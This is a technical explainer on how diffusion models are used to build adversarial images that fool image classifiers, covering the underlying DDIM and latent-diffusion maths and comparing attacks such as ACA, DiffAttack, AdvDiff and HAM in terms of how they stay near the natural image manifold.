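# How diffusion-based adversarial attacks drift off the natural image manifold, and how they are kept on it

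## Diffusion models, adversarial images and the natural image manifold

An adversarial attack on an image classifier creates an image that the classifier labels wrongly but a person would label correctly. Early attacks added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph. Some newer attacks use a diffusion model, the kind of image generator behind systems such as Stable Diffusion, to redraw the photograph slightly. This alters textures, colours or shapes in ways that look natural but change the classifier's label.

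A diffusion model builds an image over many steps, and errors at one step carry into the next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* that in existing attacks, small errors accumulate until the image leaves the "data manifold", the region of image space near which natural images lie. They designed their own attack, HAM (Hierarchical Attacks with Manifold Awareness), to keep the image on the manifold.

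### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version of the method on which most later work rests. They take a clean image $x_0$, treat it as a long list of numbers, and mix in random noise over $T$ steps. The noise goes in little by little, but a single formula gives the result after any number of steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

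Here $t$ is the timestep, running from 0 (clean) to $T$ (all noise), and $\epsilon$ is an array of the same size as the image, filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows and sets how much of the image remains. The squares of the two coefficients add up to 1, so adding noise doesn't increase the overall scale of the values. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps, with the variance of the added noise rising from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. On that schedule $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}$ is about 0.006, so almost none of the image remains at the last step.

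Each training step picks an image, a timestep and some noise at random, forms $x_t$, and uses a neural network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ to predict the noise. It then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the squared error. Every training input therefore comes from applying the formula above to a real image. Training doesn't guarantee a sensible prediction for a noisy image that an attacker has altered, because that image doesn't come from the formula.

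A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the clean image. Putting the predicted noise in place of the true noise and solving for $x_0$ gives the denoised estimate:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

For a perfectly trained network, this equals the average of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by how probable each one is given $x_t$ (Tweedie's formula). When $x_t$ is mostly noise, many images could have produced it, so their average is blurry. Generating a sharp image therefore takes repeated small steps instead of one large one.

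Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, introduced the stepping rule that most of the attacks rely on, known as DDIM:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The rule estimates the clean image, then adds the predicted noise back at a slightly lower level. (Song and colleagues write $\alpha_t$ for the quantity that Ho and colleagues write $\bar\alpha_t$.) The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds fresh random noise at every step, whereas this one adds none, so the starting array $x_T$ alone determines the final image. The rule can also take larger steps, and Song and colleagues needed only 20 to 100 of them to get images comparable to those from the 1,000-step sampler.

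### Latents, inversion and prompts

Running diffusion on raw pixels takes a lot of computation. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the process into a smaller space. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses the image $x$ into a latent $z_0 = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the diffusion model adds and removes noise there, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$ turns the finished latent back into pixels. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 × 512 image becomes a 64 × 64 grid with a few numbers at each position. The formulas above still apply, with $z$ in place of $x$.

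Rombach and colleagues train the encoder and decoder separately, before the diffusion model, and penalise patches that look unrealistic to keep reconstructions "confined to the image manifold". An attacker who perturbs a latent therefore changes the pixels only through a decoder that favours plausible texture. Wang and colleagues say diffusion-based attacks avoid the grainy noise of older attacks because they work in latent space.

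Most of these attacks start from an existing photograph, so they first need a noisy latent from which the model would regenerate it. Because DDIM is deterministic, one can run it backwards, a procedure called DDIM inversion:

$$z_{t+1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t+1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$$

where $\hat z_0$ is the denoised estimate computed from $z_t$. There is a small cheat in this. Undoing a DDIM step exactly would require the noise prediction at $z_{t+1}$, which is the very thing one is looking for, so the formula borrows the prediction at $z_t$. *Inversion-DPO* (2025) gives the usual justification, that predictions at neighbouring steps are close when there are many steps. With few steps they are not so close. Song and colleagues encoded and then regenerated the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pictures, and measured the mean squared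 error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.014 with 10 steps, 0.0023 with 50 and 0.0001 with 500. The first figure corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of the full brightness range, the second to about 5%. Some discrepancy is there, in other words, before any attack begins.

Text enters through cross-attention, a type of network layer in which each position in the image weighs the words of the prompt and draws information from them. The network then makes a prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C)$ that depends on the prompt $C$, or $\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$ if the prompt is empty. In practice the prompt alone has too weak an effect. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, strengthened it by training one network for both cases, blanking out the condition at random, and combining its two predictions when generating. In the form that the attack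 literature uses, classifier-free guidance (CFG) is

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,C) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, and with $w = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary prompted prediction. With $w$ above 1 it extrapolates beyond that prediction. (Ho and Salimans's $w$ is smaller by one.) *CFG++* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual range at 5 to 30 and attributes both poor DDIM inversion and departures from the manifold to the way CFG uses such values.

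Classifier guidance, which preceded classifier-free guidance, adds at each step the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for the desired class, which is the direction that most increases the classifier's confidence. Ho and Salimans wanted guidance without a classifier because this could be read as a gradient-based adversarial attack, and its good scores on classifier-based quality measures might come from fooling the classifier behind the measure. Designers of diffusion-based attacks use such gradients to fool classifiers deliberately.

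### Kinds of adversarial image

Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give definitions that separate the main kinds. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label and $O(x)$ for the label that a perfect human judge would give. A pixel-bounded adversarial example is a natural image $x$ plus a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$\|\delta\|_p \le r \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta) \neq O(x+\delta)$$

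The bound $r$ limits the size of the perturbation $\delta$. With $p=\infty$ it caps the change to any single pixel value, and with $p=2$ it caps the Euclidean length of $\delta$. Attackers choose $r$ small enough that people should not notice the difference, but people often notice it anyway.

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Shu, Kushman and colleagues (2018) dropped the bound on perturbation size. They trained a generative adversarial network, an older type of image generator, to produce images of a chosen class, then searched its latent space for images that a classifier got wrong. Human judges confirmed that the images belonged to the class. The images fooled classifiers protected by strong adversarial training and by certified defences, whose certificates cover only perturbations smaller than $r$ and so don't apply to this attack.

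Without a norm bound, any image with $f(x) \neq O(x)$ formally counts as an unrestricted adversarial example, even if it looks unnatural. In practice, researchers also require the image to look natural. A computer can check a norm quickly, but it has no comparable test for looking natural, and much of the discussion of manifolds in this literature is an attempt to make that requirement precise.

Natural adversarial examples are ordinary, unaltered photographs that a classifier misclassifies. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced the best-known collection, ImageNet-A. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), it holds 7,500 photographs from 200 of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, the standard benchmark for classifiers. Its makers ran candidate photographs through a standard network, ResNet-50, and discarded those it labelled correctly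 or misclassified with low confidence. Many other classifiers also fail on the remaining photographs. Collins and colleagues, following earlier work, attribute this to shortcuts that the classifiers share. For example, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may miss a shark lying on sand, and so may any other classifier whose training photographs had the same bias. Such a photograph fits the formula for a pixel-bounded example with $\delta = 0$, but in practice it differs because a defence has no perturbation to remove.

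To compute a perturbation, an attacker normally needs the classifier's gradients, which requires access to its internals. If the classifier is closed, the attacker uses gradients from a surrogate model instead and hopes that the resulting image also fools the target. An attack transfers when it fools a target other than the surrogate. This is called a "black-box" result, as opposed to a "white-box" result, where the surrogate and target are the same model. Transfer can be much harder to achieve than white-box success. In tests by Wang and colleagues, DIM, a pixel-bounded attack designed for transfer, fooled ResNet-50 in 95.3% of cases with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, while the same images fooled ViT-B, a transformer classifier, in 19.9%.

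### What "on the manifold" means

A 512 × 512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. Almost all choices of these numbers produce something like television static, and recognisable scenes occupy a very small part of the space of possible images. The manifold hypothesis is the stronger claim that data such as images lie on unknown surfaces, or submanifolds, of much lower dimension than the space around them (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025, *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*). The dimension of the surface is the number of independent ways an image can vary and still look natural, such as turning the head a little, moving the light or lengthening the shadow. The usual analogy is a curved sheet of paper, which is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

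The hypothesis is useful but imprecise. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) describes the manifold's low dimension as "an empirical and conjectural premise", supported by dimension estimates and by the success of models with narrow bottlenecks. It adds that real images concentrate near such a surface rather than exactly on it. *3L-D* (2026), a paper on low-light photography, mentions that different classes of image may occupy separate manifolds of different dimensions.

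Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GeoEdit*, use a picture that accommodates the imprecision. They treat the manifold $\mathcal{M}$ as the centreline of a thin tube. Any point $x$ in the tube has a unique nearest point $\pi(x)$ on the manifold, so one can write

$$x = \pi(x) + s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ points straight away from the surface and its length is the distance off it. Directions along the surface are tangent directions, and those perpendicular to it are normal directions. An image is "on" the manifold, in the loose sense in which nearly everyone uses the word, if $s(x)$ is small enough to leave it inside the tube, and "off" it otherwise. Being on the manifold does not mean resembling the photograph one started from. A long walk in tangent directions can turn one dog into another, or into a cat, without ever passing through an unnatural image.

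The same terms apply to partly denoised latents. Each timestep has a noisy manifold, the region where natural images end up after that timestep's amount of noise is added. A sample drifts when it moves further and further from the noisy manifold for its timestep.

There is no equation for the natural image manifold, only a finite number of photographs that lie near it, so every method meant to keep images on it has to approximate it, usually with the diffusion model itself. Some theoretical results support this choice. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) cites one earlier result giving conditions under which diffusion models recover the data manifold, and another showing that they encode it by approximating its normal directions. Leung and colleagues describe a way to estimate the manifold's local dimension from the rate at which a diffusion model's log-density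 changes as noise is added, but they note that the first proof that this works assumed a flat manifold, which they call highly unrealistic.

The methods mostly assume this correspondence. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that their sampler's outputs land inside the tube. HAM uses the latents recovered by inverting the clean photograph as its on-manifold reference. A report that an attack "stays on the manifold" therefore means that it stays on a particular model's approximation of the manifold, learned from a particular set of images. That approximation could differ considerably from the actual manifold for a photograph unlike anything in the training set.

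### Broken images and imperceptible perturbations

An image can be off the manifold in two ways, and papers do not always specify which. It can have visible defects, such as smeared texture, oversaturated colour or an extra limb, or it can look flawless but differ from a natural image by a perturbation too faint to see. Pixel-bounded attacks are designed to produce the second kind.

Collins and colleagues suspect that diffusion-based attacks also often end up in a pocket of adversarial images "imperceptibly close to the natural image manifold". They hypothesise that this happens because the diffusion model pulls the sample towards natural images while the classifier's gradient pulls it towards the nearest region with the wrong label. In one of their examples, the images that an attack generated with and without the adversarial gradient differed by no more than a pixel-bounded perturbation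 would. When they suppressed the imperceptible component by averaging the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, the gradient alone no longer led to natural adversarial examples. They suggest that if the starting point is too far from any such example, the gradient pushes the sample off the manifold altogether.

A correction that repairs broken images may not remove imperceptible perturbations. Images can also fool a classifier without leaving the manifold, as the real photographs in ImageNet-A do.

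### Three measures

None of the standard measures gives an image's distance from a manifold, true or learned. Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of adversarial images that the target model misclassifies. Its baseline is above zero because classifiers also make mistakes on clean images. In Wang and colleagues' test set, the target model Swin-B misclassifies 4.1% of the unaltered photographs, and Mixer-L misclassifies 23.5%.

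Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares two sets of images. It passes both through a network called Inception, summarises each set's features by their mean and covariance, and computes the distance between the two summaries. A lower value means the sets are more similar. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the unaltered photographs score 57.8, and an attack's FID there can be interpreted only relative to this baseline.

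LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares two images, here the adversarial image and its original, by the differences between the activations they produce in a trained network, weighted to agree with human judgements of similarity. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similar images. An attack that replaced a photograph with a flawless picture of something else would get a high score while staying on the manifold, and a faint pixel perturbation that moved the image off the manifold could get a very low one.

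## Where diffusion-based attacks insert the perturbation

An attacker who has inverted a photograph can perturb the prompt, the noisy latent where denoising starts, or any later latent as the image is regenerated. Attack designs since 2023 differ mainly in how often they intervene. A single-latent attack optimises one noisy latent and leaves the remaining denoising to the sampler, while a stepwise attack adds a perturbation at many denoising steps. Three of the papers have a first author named Chen, so attack names are easier to follow than author names.

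### Changing one latent

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced ACA (Adversarial Content Attack) in *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*. They used Stable Diffusion's latent space as a stand-in for the natural image manifold, reasoning that an image moved within that space would stay natural.

ACA first uses a captioning model to generate a prompt for the photograph. It then runs DDIM inversion through all 50 steps of its schedule and stores the latents $z^*_0, \dots, z^*_T$, which range from the clean photograph to nearly pure noise. Inversion uses a guidance scale of $w = 1$, but regeneration uses Stable Diffusion's default of 7.5, which amplifies small inversion errors enough to leave visible artefacts in the regenerated photograph.

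ACA prevents this with null-text inversion, a technique that Mokady and colleagues had developed for image editing. The empty prompt in classifier-free guidance enters the network as an embedding, a list of numbers that one can adjust like any other. Null-text inversion gives each timestep its own version, $\varnothing_t$, and tunes it so that a guided step lands on the stored latent:

$$\min_{\varnothing_t}\ \big\|\, z^*_{t-1} - z_{t-1}(\bar z_t, t, C, \varnothing_t)\,\big\|_2^2$$

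Here $\bar z_t$ is the latent the sampler has reached and $C$ is the prompt. With $w = 7.5$, the empty-prompt prediction has a weight of $1 - w = -6.5$ in the guidance formula, so a small change to $\varnothing_t$ changes the latent a lot. ACA takes ten gradient steps on each embedding before moving to the next timestep. Because each optimisation starts from $\bar z_t$ rather than the stored $z^*_t$, it can also correct error left by the previous one.

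The repair works well. Across ten classifiers, the average misclassification rate was 6.83% on the original photographs and 7.36% on the reconstructions. When an attack raises this rate further, almost all of the increase therefore comes from the attack rather than from reconstructing the image with the diffusion model.

After inversion, three things determine the image: the noisy latent $\bar z_T$, the 50 tuned embeddings and the prompt. Chen, Li and colleagues left the embeddings alone because they preserve the quality of the reconstruction, and the prompt because it carries the meaning. They put the perturbation $\delta$ into the latent:

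$$\max_{\delta}\; L_{\text{ce}}(\bar x, y) - 0.1\,\text{MSE}(\bar x, x) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.1$$

In this formula $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its true label and $\bar x$ the image denoised from $\bar z_T + \delta$. The cross-entropy loss $L_{\text{ce}}$ rises as the classifier's confidence in the true label falls, and the mean squared error penalises images that differ greatly from the original. The numbers in a fully inverted latent are roughly standard normal, so the cap on $\delta$ lets each one move by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

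ACA then updates $\delta$ ten times. Each time, it denoises $\bar z_T + \delta$ all the way to an image, computes the loss, shifts every number in $\delta$ up or down by 0.04 according to the sign of the gradient (with momentum from earlier rounds), and clips $\delta$ to the cap. It then denoises once more to produce the adversarial image. On an A100 GPU, inversion took 60 seconds per image and the attack another 65.

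DiffAttack, which Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, follows the same outline but starts much closer to the original image. It inverts only 5 of the 20 steps in its schedule, so the latent still holds most of the picture. Diffusion models set an image's layout in the early denoising steps and fill in detail later, and DiffAttack adds its perturbation after the layout is fixed.

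DiffAttack optimises the latent directly for 30 iterations, with no cap on the perturbation. Two extra loss terms, both computed from attention maps inside the diffusion model, restrain and steer the optimisation. The first preserves structure by keeping the self-attention maps, which show what parts of the image resemble each other, close to those of an unperturbed copy. The second minimises the variance of the cross-attention maps, which show how strongly each position responds to the name of the object. This spreads attention evenly over the image instead of letting it settle on the object. Chen, Chen and colleagues describe this as deceiving the diffusion model itself, which they treat as a second, implicit classifier.

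In their ablation, the choice of starting latent improved image quality far more than the two safeguards together. Inverting 10 of the 20 steps with no other safeguards gave an FID of 97.9, while inverting 5 gave 66.7. The self-attention term lowered it to 63.5, and null-text inversion to 62.3. In the journal version of the DiffAttack paper, they also tried inverting 5 steps of a 10-step schedule, which again starts halfway to noise. They left the results out of the comparison because the attack had completely changed the structure of the images.

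The same version tests the prompt as a place to attack. There the attacker optimises the prompt's embedding so that the classifier predicts its second most likely label. Against Inception-v3, the surrogate, this worked about as well as changing the latent, with accuracy falling to 13.4% compared with 13.9%. It hardly worked against ten other classifiers, which still labelled 80.1% of the images correctly on average, compared with 65.4% when the perturbation went into the latent. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that text is too high-level to control small areas of the image. *SCA* (2024), which presents a later attack, gives a different reason for leaving the prompt alone: the prompt holds much of the information that keeps the image's meaning constant.

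### Differentiating through the denoising steps

A single-latent attack needs to know how a change in the noisy latent affects the classifier's loss many steps later. The chain rule gives the answer as a product:

$$\nabla_{z_T} L = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

Every factor after the first involves the whole noise-prediction network. Computing them by backpropagation normally requires keeping the network's intermediate results from every step in memory until the backward pass reaches them. With 50 steps, and two predictions per step because of classifier-free guidance, memory must hold 100 sets of intermediate results from a large network. Chen, Li and colleagues found that this exceeded their available memory, and *SCA* reports the same problem.

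ACA replaces the whole product with a constant, an approximation that Chen, Li and colleagues call the skip gradient. They solve the noising formula for $z_0$ and differentiate with the noise $\epsilon$ held fixed, which gives $\partial z_0 / \partial z_t = 1/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, or about 14.58 at the last timestep of Stable Diffusion. ACA then multiplies the classifier's gradient at the denoised latent $z_0$ by 14.58 and uses the result as the gradient at the noisy latent $z_t$.

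This is a drastic simplification. The noise is not fixed during denoising, because the network predicts it afresh from each latent, and a change at one position can affect its prediction everywhere else. Any positive constant would also produce the same update, because ACA divides each gradient by its total size before adding it to the momentum and then uses only the sign. In effect, ACA computes which way each number in the finished latent should move and moves the corresponding number in the starting noise the same way. This rule succeeds often enough to make ACA a strong attack, but it ignores how the denoising steps transform the perturbation.

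Gradient checkpointing is an exact alternative. The program stores only the small latents between steps and reruns each step when the backward pass reaches it. This cuts memory use to roughly that of one step, but it takes more computing time because each step needs an extra forward pass. A chain of 50 steps repeated over ten rounds needs 500 of them. DiffAttack reduces both memory use and computing time by differentiating through only 5 steps.

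### Perturbing at every step

Stepwise attacks also date from 2023. One of them, *AdvDiffuser* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023), builds on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial method. PGD repeatedly takes a small step that increases the classifier's loss, then pulls the image back if it has moved more than a fixed distance from its starting point.

AdvDiffuser perturbs the image's pixels at every timestep. The diffusion model takes an ordinary denoising step, PGD perturbs the result, and the perturbed image goes into the next step. PGD limits the perturbation to a ball whose radius is a fixed fraction of that step's noise scale, 0.1 for the small CIFAR-10 images and 0.4 for ImageNet, so the perturbation is always smaller than the noise and shrinks along with it. AdvDiffuser can start from random noise, without a photograph, and in one test it generated women's faces that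 a gender classifier labelled as male. When there is a photograph to imitate, AdvDiffuser also blends a noised copy of the photograph into the most important regions at each step.

On ImageNet the attack takes 400 denoising steps with up to 25 PGD iterations each, or at most 10,000 gradients per image. Each gradient takes relatively little compute because it passes only through the classifier, not the diffusion model. PGD also stops as soon as the classifier mislabels the image, so it probably changes the image very little in the early steps, when the image is still nearly all noise and the classifier is unlikely to label it correctly.

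Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, objected that PGD has no place in the mathematics of sampling. A diffusion model draws each new image from a particular distribution, they argued, and an arbitrary shove changes that process and can lower the quality of what comes out. They replaced it with a form of classifier guidance. Let $x_{t-1}$ be the result of an ordinary denoising step for the true class $y$, and let $y_a$ be the wrong label that the attacker wants. AdvDiff then moves to

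$$x'_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\, g, \qquad g = \nabla_x \log p_f(y_a \mid x)\ \text{ at }\ x = x_{t-1}$$

where $p_f(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label $y_a$, $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise that the sampler adds at that step, and $s$ sets the strength of the attack. This is ordinary classifier guidance with the wrong label put in, while classifier-free guidance continues to pull the image towards the right one.

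The factor $\sigma_t^2$ comes from a short calculation, which is the usual justification for classifier guidance. A denoising step draws $x$ from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_t^2$. Conditioning on the label $y_a$ multiplies the density at each $x$ by $p_f(y_a \mid x)$. If $\log p_f$ is close to linear over so short a distance, with gradient $g$, the logarithm of the product is, up to a constant,

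$$-\frac{\|x-\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + g\cdot x \;=\; -\frac{\|x-(\mu+\sigma_t^2 g)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{const}$$

This is the same normal distribution with its mean shifted by $\sigma_t^2 g$. The calculation gives the shift for $s = 1$, and a larger $s$ moves the mean further than the calculation justifies.

With this scaling, a gradient of a given length moves the image 200 times as far at the start of denoising as at the end, if the noise schedule is that of Ho and colleagues and $\sigma_t^2$ equals the variance that the forward process adds at the same step. Deterministic DDIM adds no noise, so $\sigma_t$ is zero and the formula would not perturb the image. Dai and colleagues therefore have a separate version for that sampler.

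AdvDiff also changes the starting noise between runs, so it combines a stepwise attack within each run with a single-latent attack across runs. After generating a complete image $x_0$, it computes the classifier's gradient there, adds a multiple of it to $x_T$ and starts again. This is much the same shortcut as ACA's skip gradient, because it applies the gradient from the finished image to the initial noise without backpropagating through the diffusion model.

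*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) keeps both parts. Its gradient step has the same form as AdvDiff's, including the factor $\sigma_t^2$. Its main addition is a way to make the result resemble a given photograph.

The classifier was trained on clean photographs, but AdvDiffuser, AdvDiff and ScoreAdv all give it an image that still contains noise. Its probabilities for such an image may mean very little, and the calculation behind $\sigma_t^2$ is only as good as those probabilities. Huang and Tang make this point when they extend ScoreAdv to image recognition, where the aim is to make one image match another. They measure the match on the denoised estimate $\hat x_0$ because the model they are attacking was trained on clean images. For classification, however, their algorithm still passes the noisy image to the classifier. Even in the recognition version, they take the gradient with respect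 to $\hat x_0$ and apply it directly to the noisy image, so the derivative again leaves out the diffusion network.

### HAM's loop

HAM, the 2026 attack by Wang and colleagues, combines repeated perturbation with a gradient based on a finished image. It inverts the photograph along a 30-step schedule but goes only as far as step 12, and it stores the clean latents $z^*_t$ along the way. Then, for each $t$ from 12 down to 1, it does the following:

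1. It simulates all the remaining denoising steps from $z_t$, decodes the result, computes the classifier's loss and takes the gradient with respect to $z_t$.
2. It perturbs $z_t$ in a direction derived from that gradient and from the momentum of earlier steps.
3. It corrects the perturbed latent by comparison with the stored $z^*_t$.
4. It takes one real denoising step, without a text prompt, to reach $z_{t-1}$, and discards the simulation.

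With $R_{t\to 0}$ for the simulated run, $\mathcal{D}$ for the decoder and $L_{\text{ce}}$ for the classifier's loss, the gradient in the first step is

$$\nabla_{z_t}\, L_{\text{ce}}\big(\mathcal{D}(R_{t\to 0}(z_t)),\, y\big)$$

The classifier therefore always receives a complete image, even when the latent is still noisy. A denoised estimate would take one network evaluation instead of up to 12, but it is blurry when much noise remains. The simulation assumes that no further perturbations will follow, which is true only at the last step. HAM deals with this by running a new simulation after every real step, so each gradient reflects the perturbations made so far, though not those still to come.

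The cost is easy to count. The first round simulates 12 steps, the next 11, and so on down to 1:

$$12 + 11 + \cdots + 1 = \frac{12 \times 13}{2} = 78$$

HAM runs 12 real steps and 78 simulated ones, 90 in total, and has to backpropagate through the simulated ones. The total grows roughly with the square of the starting step. If HAM started at step 30, it would need 30 real steps and 465 simulated ones. Wang and colleagues say they start late to save computation and to direct the attack at fine detail instead of layout.

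The table compares this with the two single-latent attacks. The step counts follow from each attack's published settings and exclude inversion and the final run that produces the image. The times come from Wang and colleagues, who ran the attacks on a single RTX 3090 consumer graphics card.

| Attack | Steps inverted | Gradient updates | Denoising steps during the attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
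| ACA | 50 of 50 | 10 | 10 × 50 = 500 | over 200 |
| DiffAttack | 5 of 20 | 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 | 29.9 |
| HAM | 12 of 30 | 12 | 78 + 12 = 90 | 21.6 |

HAM, a stepwise attack with nested simulations, needs the least compute of the three because it computes only one gradient per timestep and starts from an intermediate timestep. ACA and DiffAttack also make two network predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without, and tune their empty-prompt embeddings before the attack begins. HAM uses no prompt, so it needs neither the second prediction nor the tuning.

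### What can go wrong with one push or many

Wang and colleagues describe what happens after the perturbation in a single-latent attack as a "free-fall", because the sampler carries the altered latent through every remaining step with no correction if it drifts. The description fits the final run, but it fits the attack as a whole slightly less well. ACA and DiffAttack repeat the denoising process in every iteration and evaluate the finished image each time. Both also penalise changes from the original, ACA in the pixels and DiffAttack in the attention maps. They can therefore reject a perturbation that produces a bad image, but they can't correct a trajectory partway through denoising. The whole perturbation has to go into one latent, and ACA's skip gradient doesn't account for how the intervening steps will transform it.

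A perturbation added earlier in denoising can disturb more of the steps that follow, as DiffAttack's images showed when the attack started halfway to noise. Zhao, Liang and colleagues write that perturbations added during denoising can "destroy the distribution of latent" and so distort the image. Their 2026 attack, *ObjectAdv*, limits this in two ways. It runs the early denoising steps normally and attacks only in the later ones, and it confines the attack to the object, which it locates from the diffusion model's cross-attention maps. Outside that region, it copies the latent of the clean image. A fast version attacks during only one denoising step and takes under 5 seconds per image.

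That danger is greater in stepwise attacks. Each perturbation can be small, but it changes the input to the network's next prediction, and the next perturbation is added to the result. Chen, Gao and colleagues counted on the denoising steps to remove conspicuous noise while leaving enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier. These aims conflict, because the attacker has to perturb more strongly if the denoiser removes the perturbation, and the perturbations accumulate if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues concede that perturbing at many steps may worsen the accumulation of errors, and they designed HAM's corrections for that reason.

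Little or nothing comes after the final perturbation to smooth it out. HAM still applies one denoising step and the decoder. AdvDiffuser adds its last PGD perturbation directly to the pixels of the finished image, where only the perturbation's small radius keeps it from being visible.

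## How small errors add up during denoising

A perturbation to a latent also changes every noise prediction that follows. Rearranging the DDIM step shows how:

$$z_{t-1} = a_t z_t - b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t), \qquad a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$$

Both coefficients are positive. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to $z_t$, the next latent changes by

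$$a_t\,\delta - b_t\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t+\delta,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

The first term carries the perturbation forward, slightly enlarged because $a_t$ is a little above 1. The second term depends on how the network's prediction changes. The step removes some of the perturbation if the predicted noise increases by the right amount, but adds a new error to the old one if the prediction changes in the wrong way.

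Drift builds up over repeated denoising steps. The perturbation moves the latent away from the inputs on which the network learned to predict noise, so the network predicts noise less accurately. This pushes the next latent further away, which makes the next prediction worse still. *Frequency Regulation for Exposure Bias Mitigation in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same loop in ordinary image generation, where the network's own errors start it. Wang and colleagues attribute artefacts in adversarial images to this loop, because accumulated perturbations make the latent out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.

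### The shell around the clean images

*Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints* (Chung, Sim and colleagues, 2022) works out where the training inputs lie. The paper is about image restoration, such as filling in a missing part of a photograph. Many restoration methods adjust the sample at every denoising step to match the surviving pixels, much as a stepwise attack adjusts it to fool a classifier.

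Suppose each image or latent consists of $n$ numbers and the clean data lie on a manifold $\mathcal{M}$ of much lower dimension $l$. Adding noise shrinks the manifold by the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ and scatters points around it. Almost all the noisy points end up at nearly the same distance from the shrunken manifold:

$$r_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{n-l}$$

At any clean point, $l$ directions run along the manifold and $n-l$ lead away from it. Noise along the manifold only changes which clean point is nearest, so the noisy point's distance from the manifold depends on the other $n-l$ directions. The squared distance is the noise variance times a sum of $n-l$ squared standard normal numbers. This sum averages $n-l$, and when it has thousands of terms, it varies little relative to its average. Chung and colleagues show that the probability of the distance falling outside a band of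 fixed relative width around $r_t$ decreases exponentially as $n-l$ grows.

The noisy manifold for each timestep $t$ is therefore a thin, hollow shell. A latent is off the manifold if it has too little noise, which puts it inside the shell, or too much, which puts it outside. As $t$ falls, the shell contracts onto the clean data.

The result assumes that the manifold is flat near each point, and the proof treats it as flat everywhere. This is a strong assumption at high noise, when $r_t$ is large and a curved manifold may bend considerably over that distance. Chung and colleagues also assume that the data are spread uniformly over the manifold, which is surely untrue of photographs. A later result about denoising depends on this second assumption, but the shell doesn't, because the bound is the same for every clean starting point.

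Training inputs lie almost entirely on these shells, so Chung and colleagues infer that predictions away from them might be inaccurate. This inference gives a reason to expect drift but does not measure it.

### Twelve pushes in 16,384 dimensions

Stable Diffusion's latent for a 512 × 512 image consists of 16,384 numbers. If the clean data were a single point and the noise level were 1, the distances of noisy latents from that point would cluster around $\sqrt{16384} = 128$, with a standard deviation of only about 0.71.

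Changing every coordinate by 0.035, up or down, is a step of length $0.035 \times 128 = 4.48$. HAM's first push is this size. It makes 12 pushes, but the later ones are smaller, and its noise level is below 1. The calculation ignores the denoising between pushes, so it shows only the geometry.

| Perturbation | Length afterwards | Standard deviations above 128 |
|---|---|---|
| One push sideways | 128.08 | 0.1 |
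| One push straight outward | 132.48 | 6.3 |
| Twelve pushes in random directions | about 128.9 | 1.3 |
| Twelve pushes sideways, all in one fixed direction | 138.8 | 15 |

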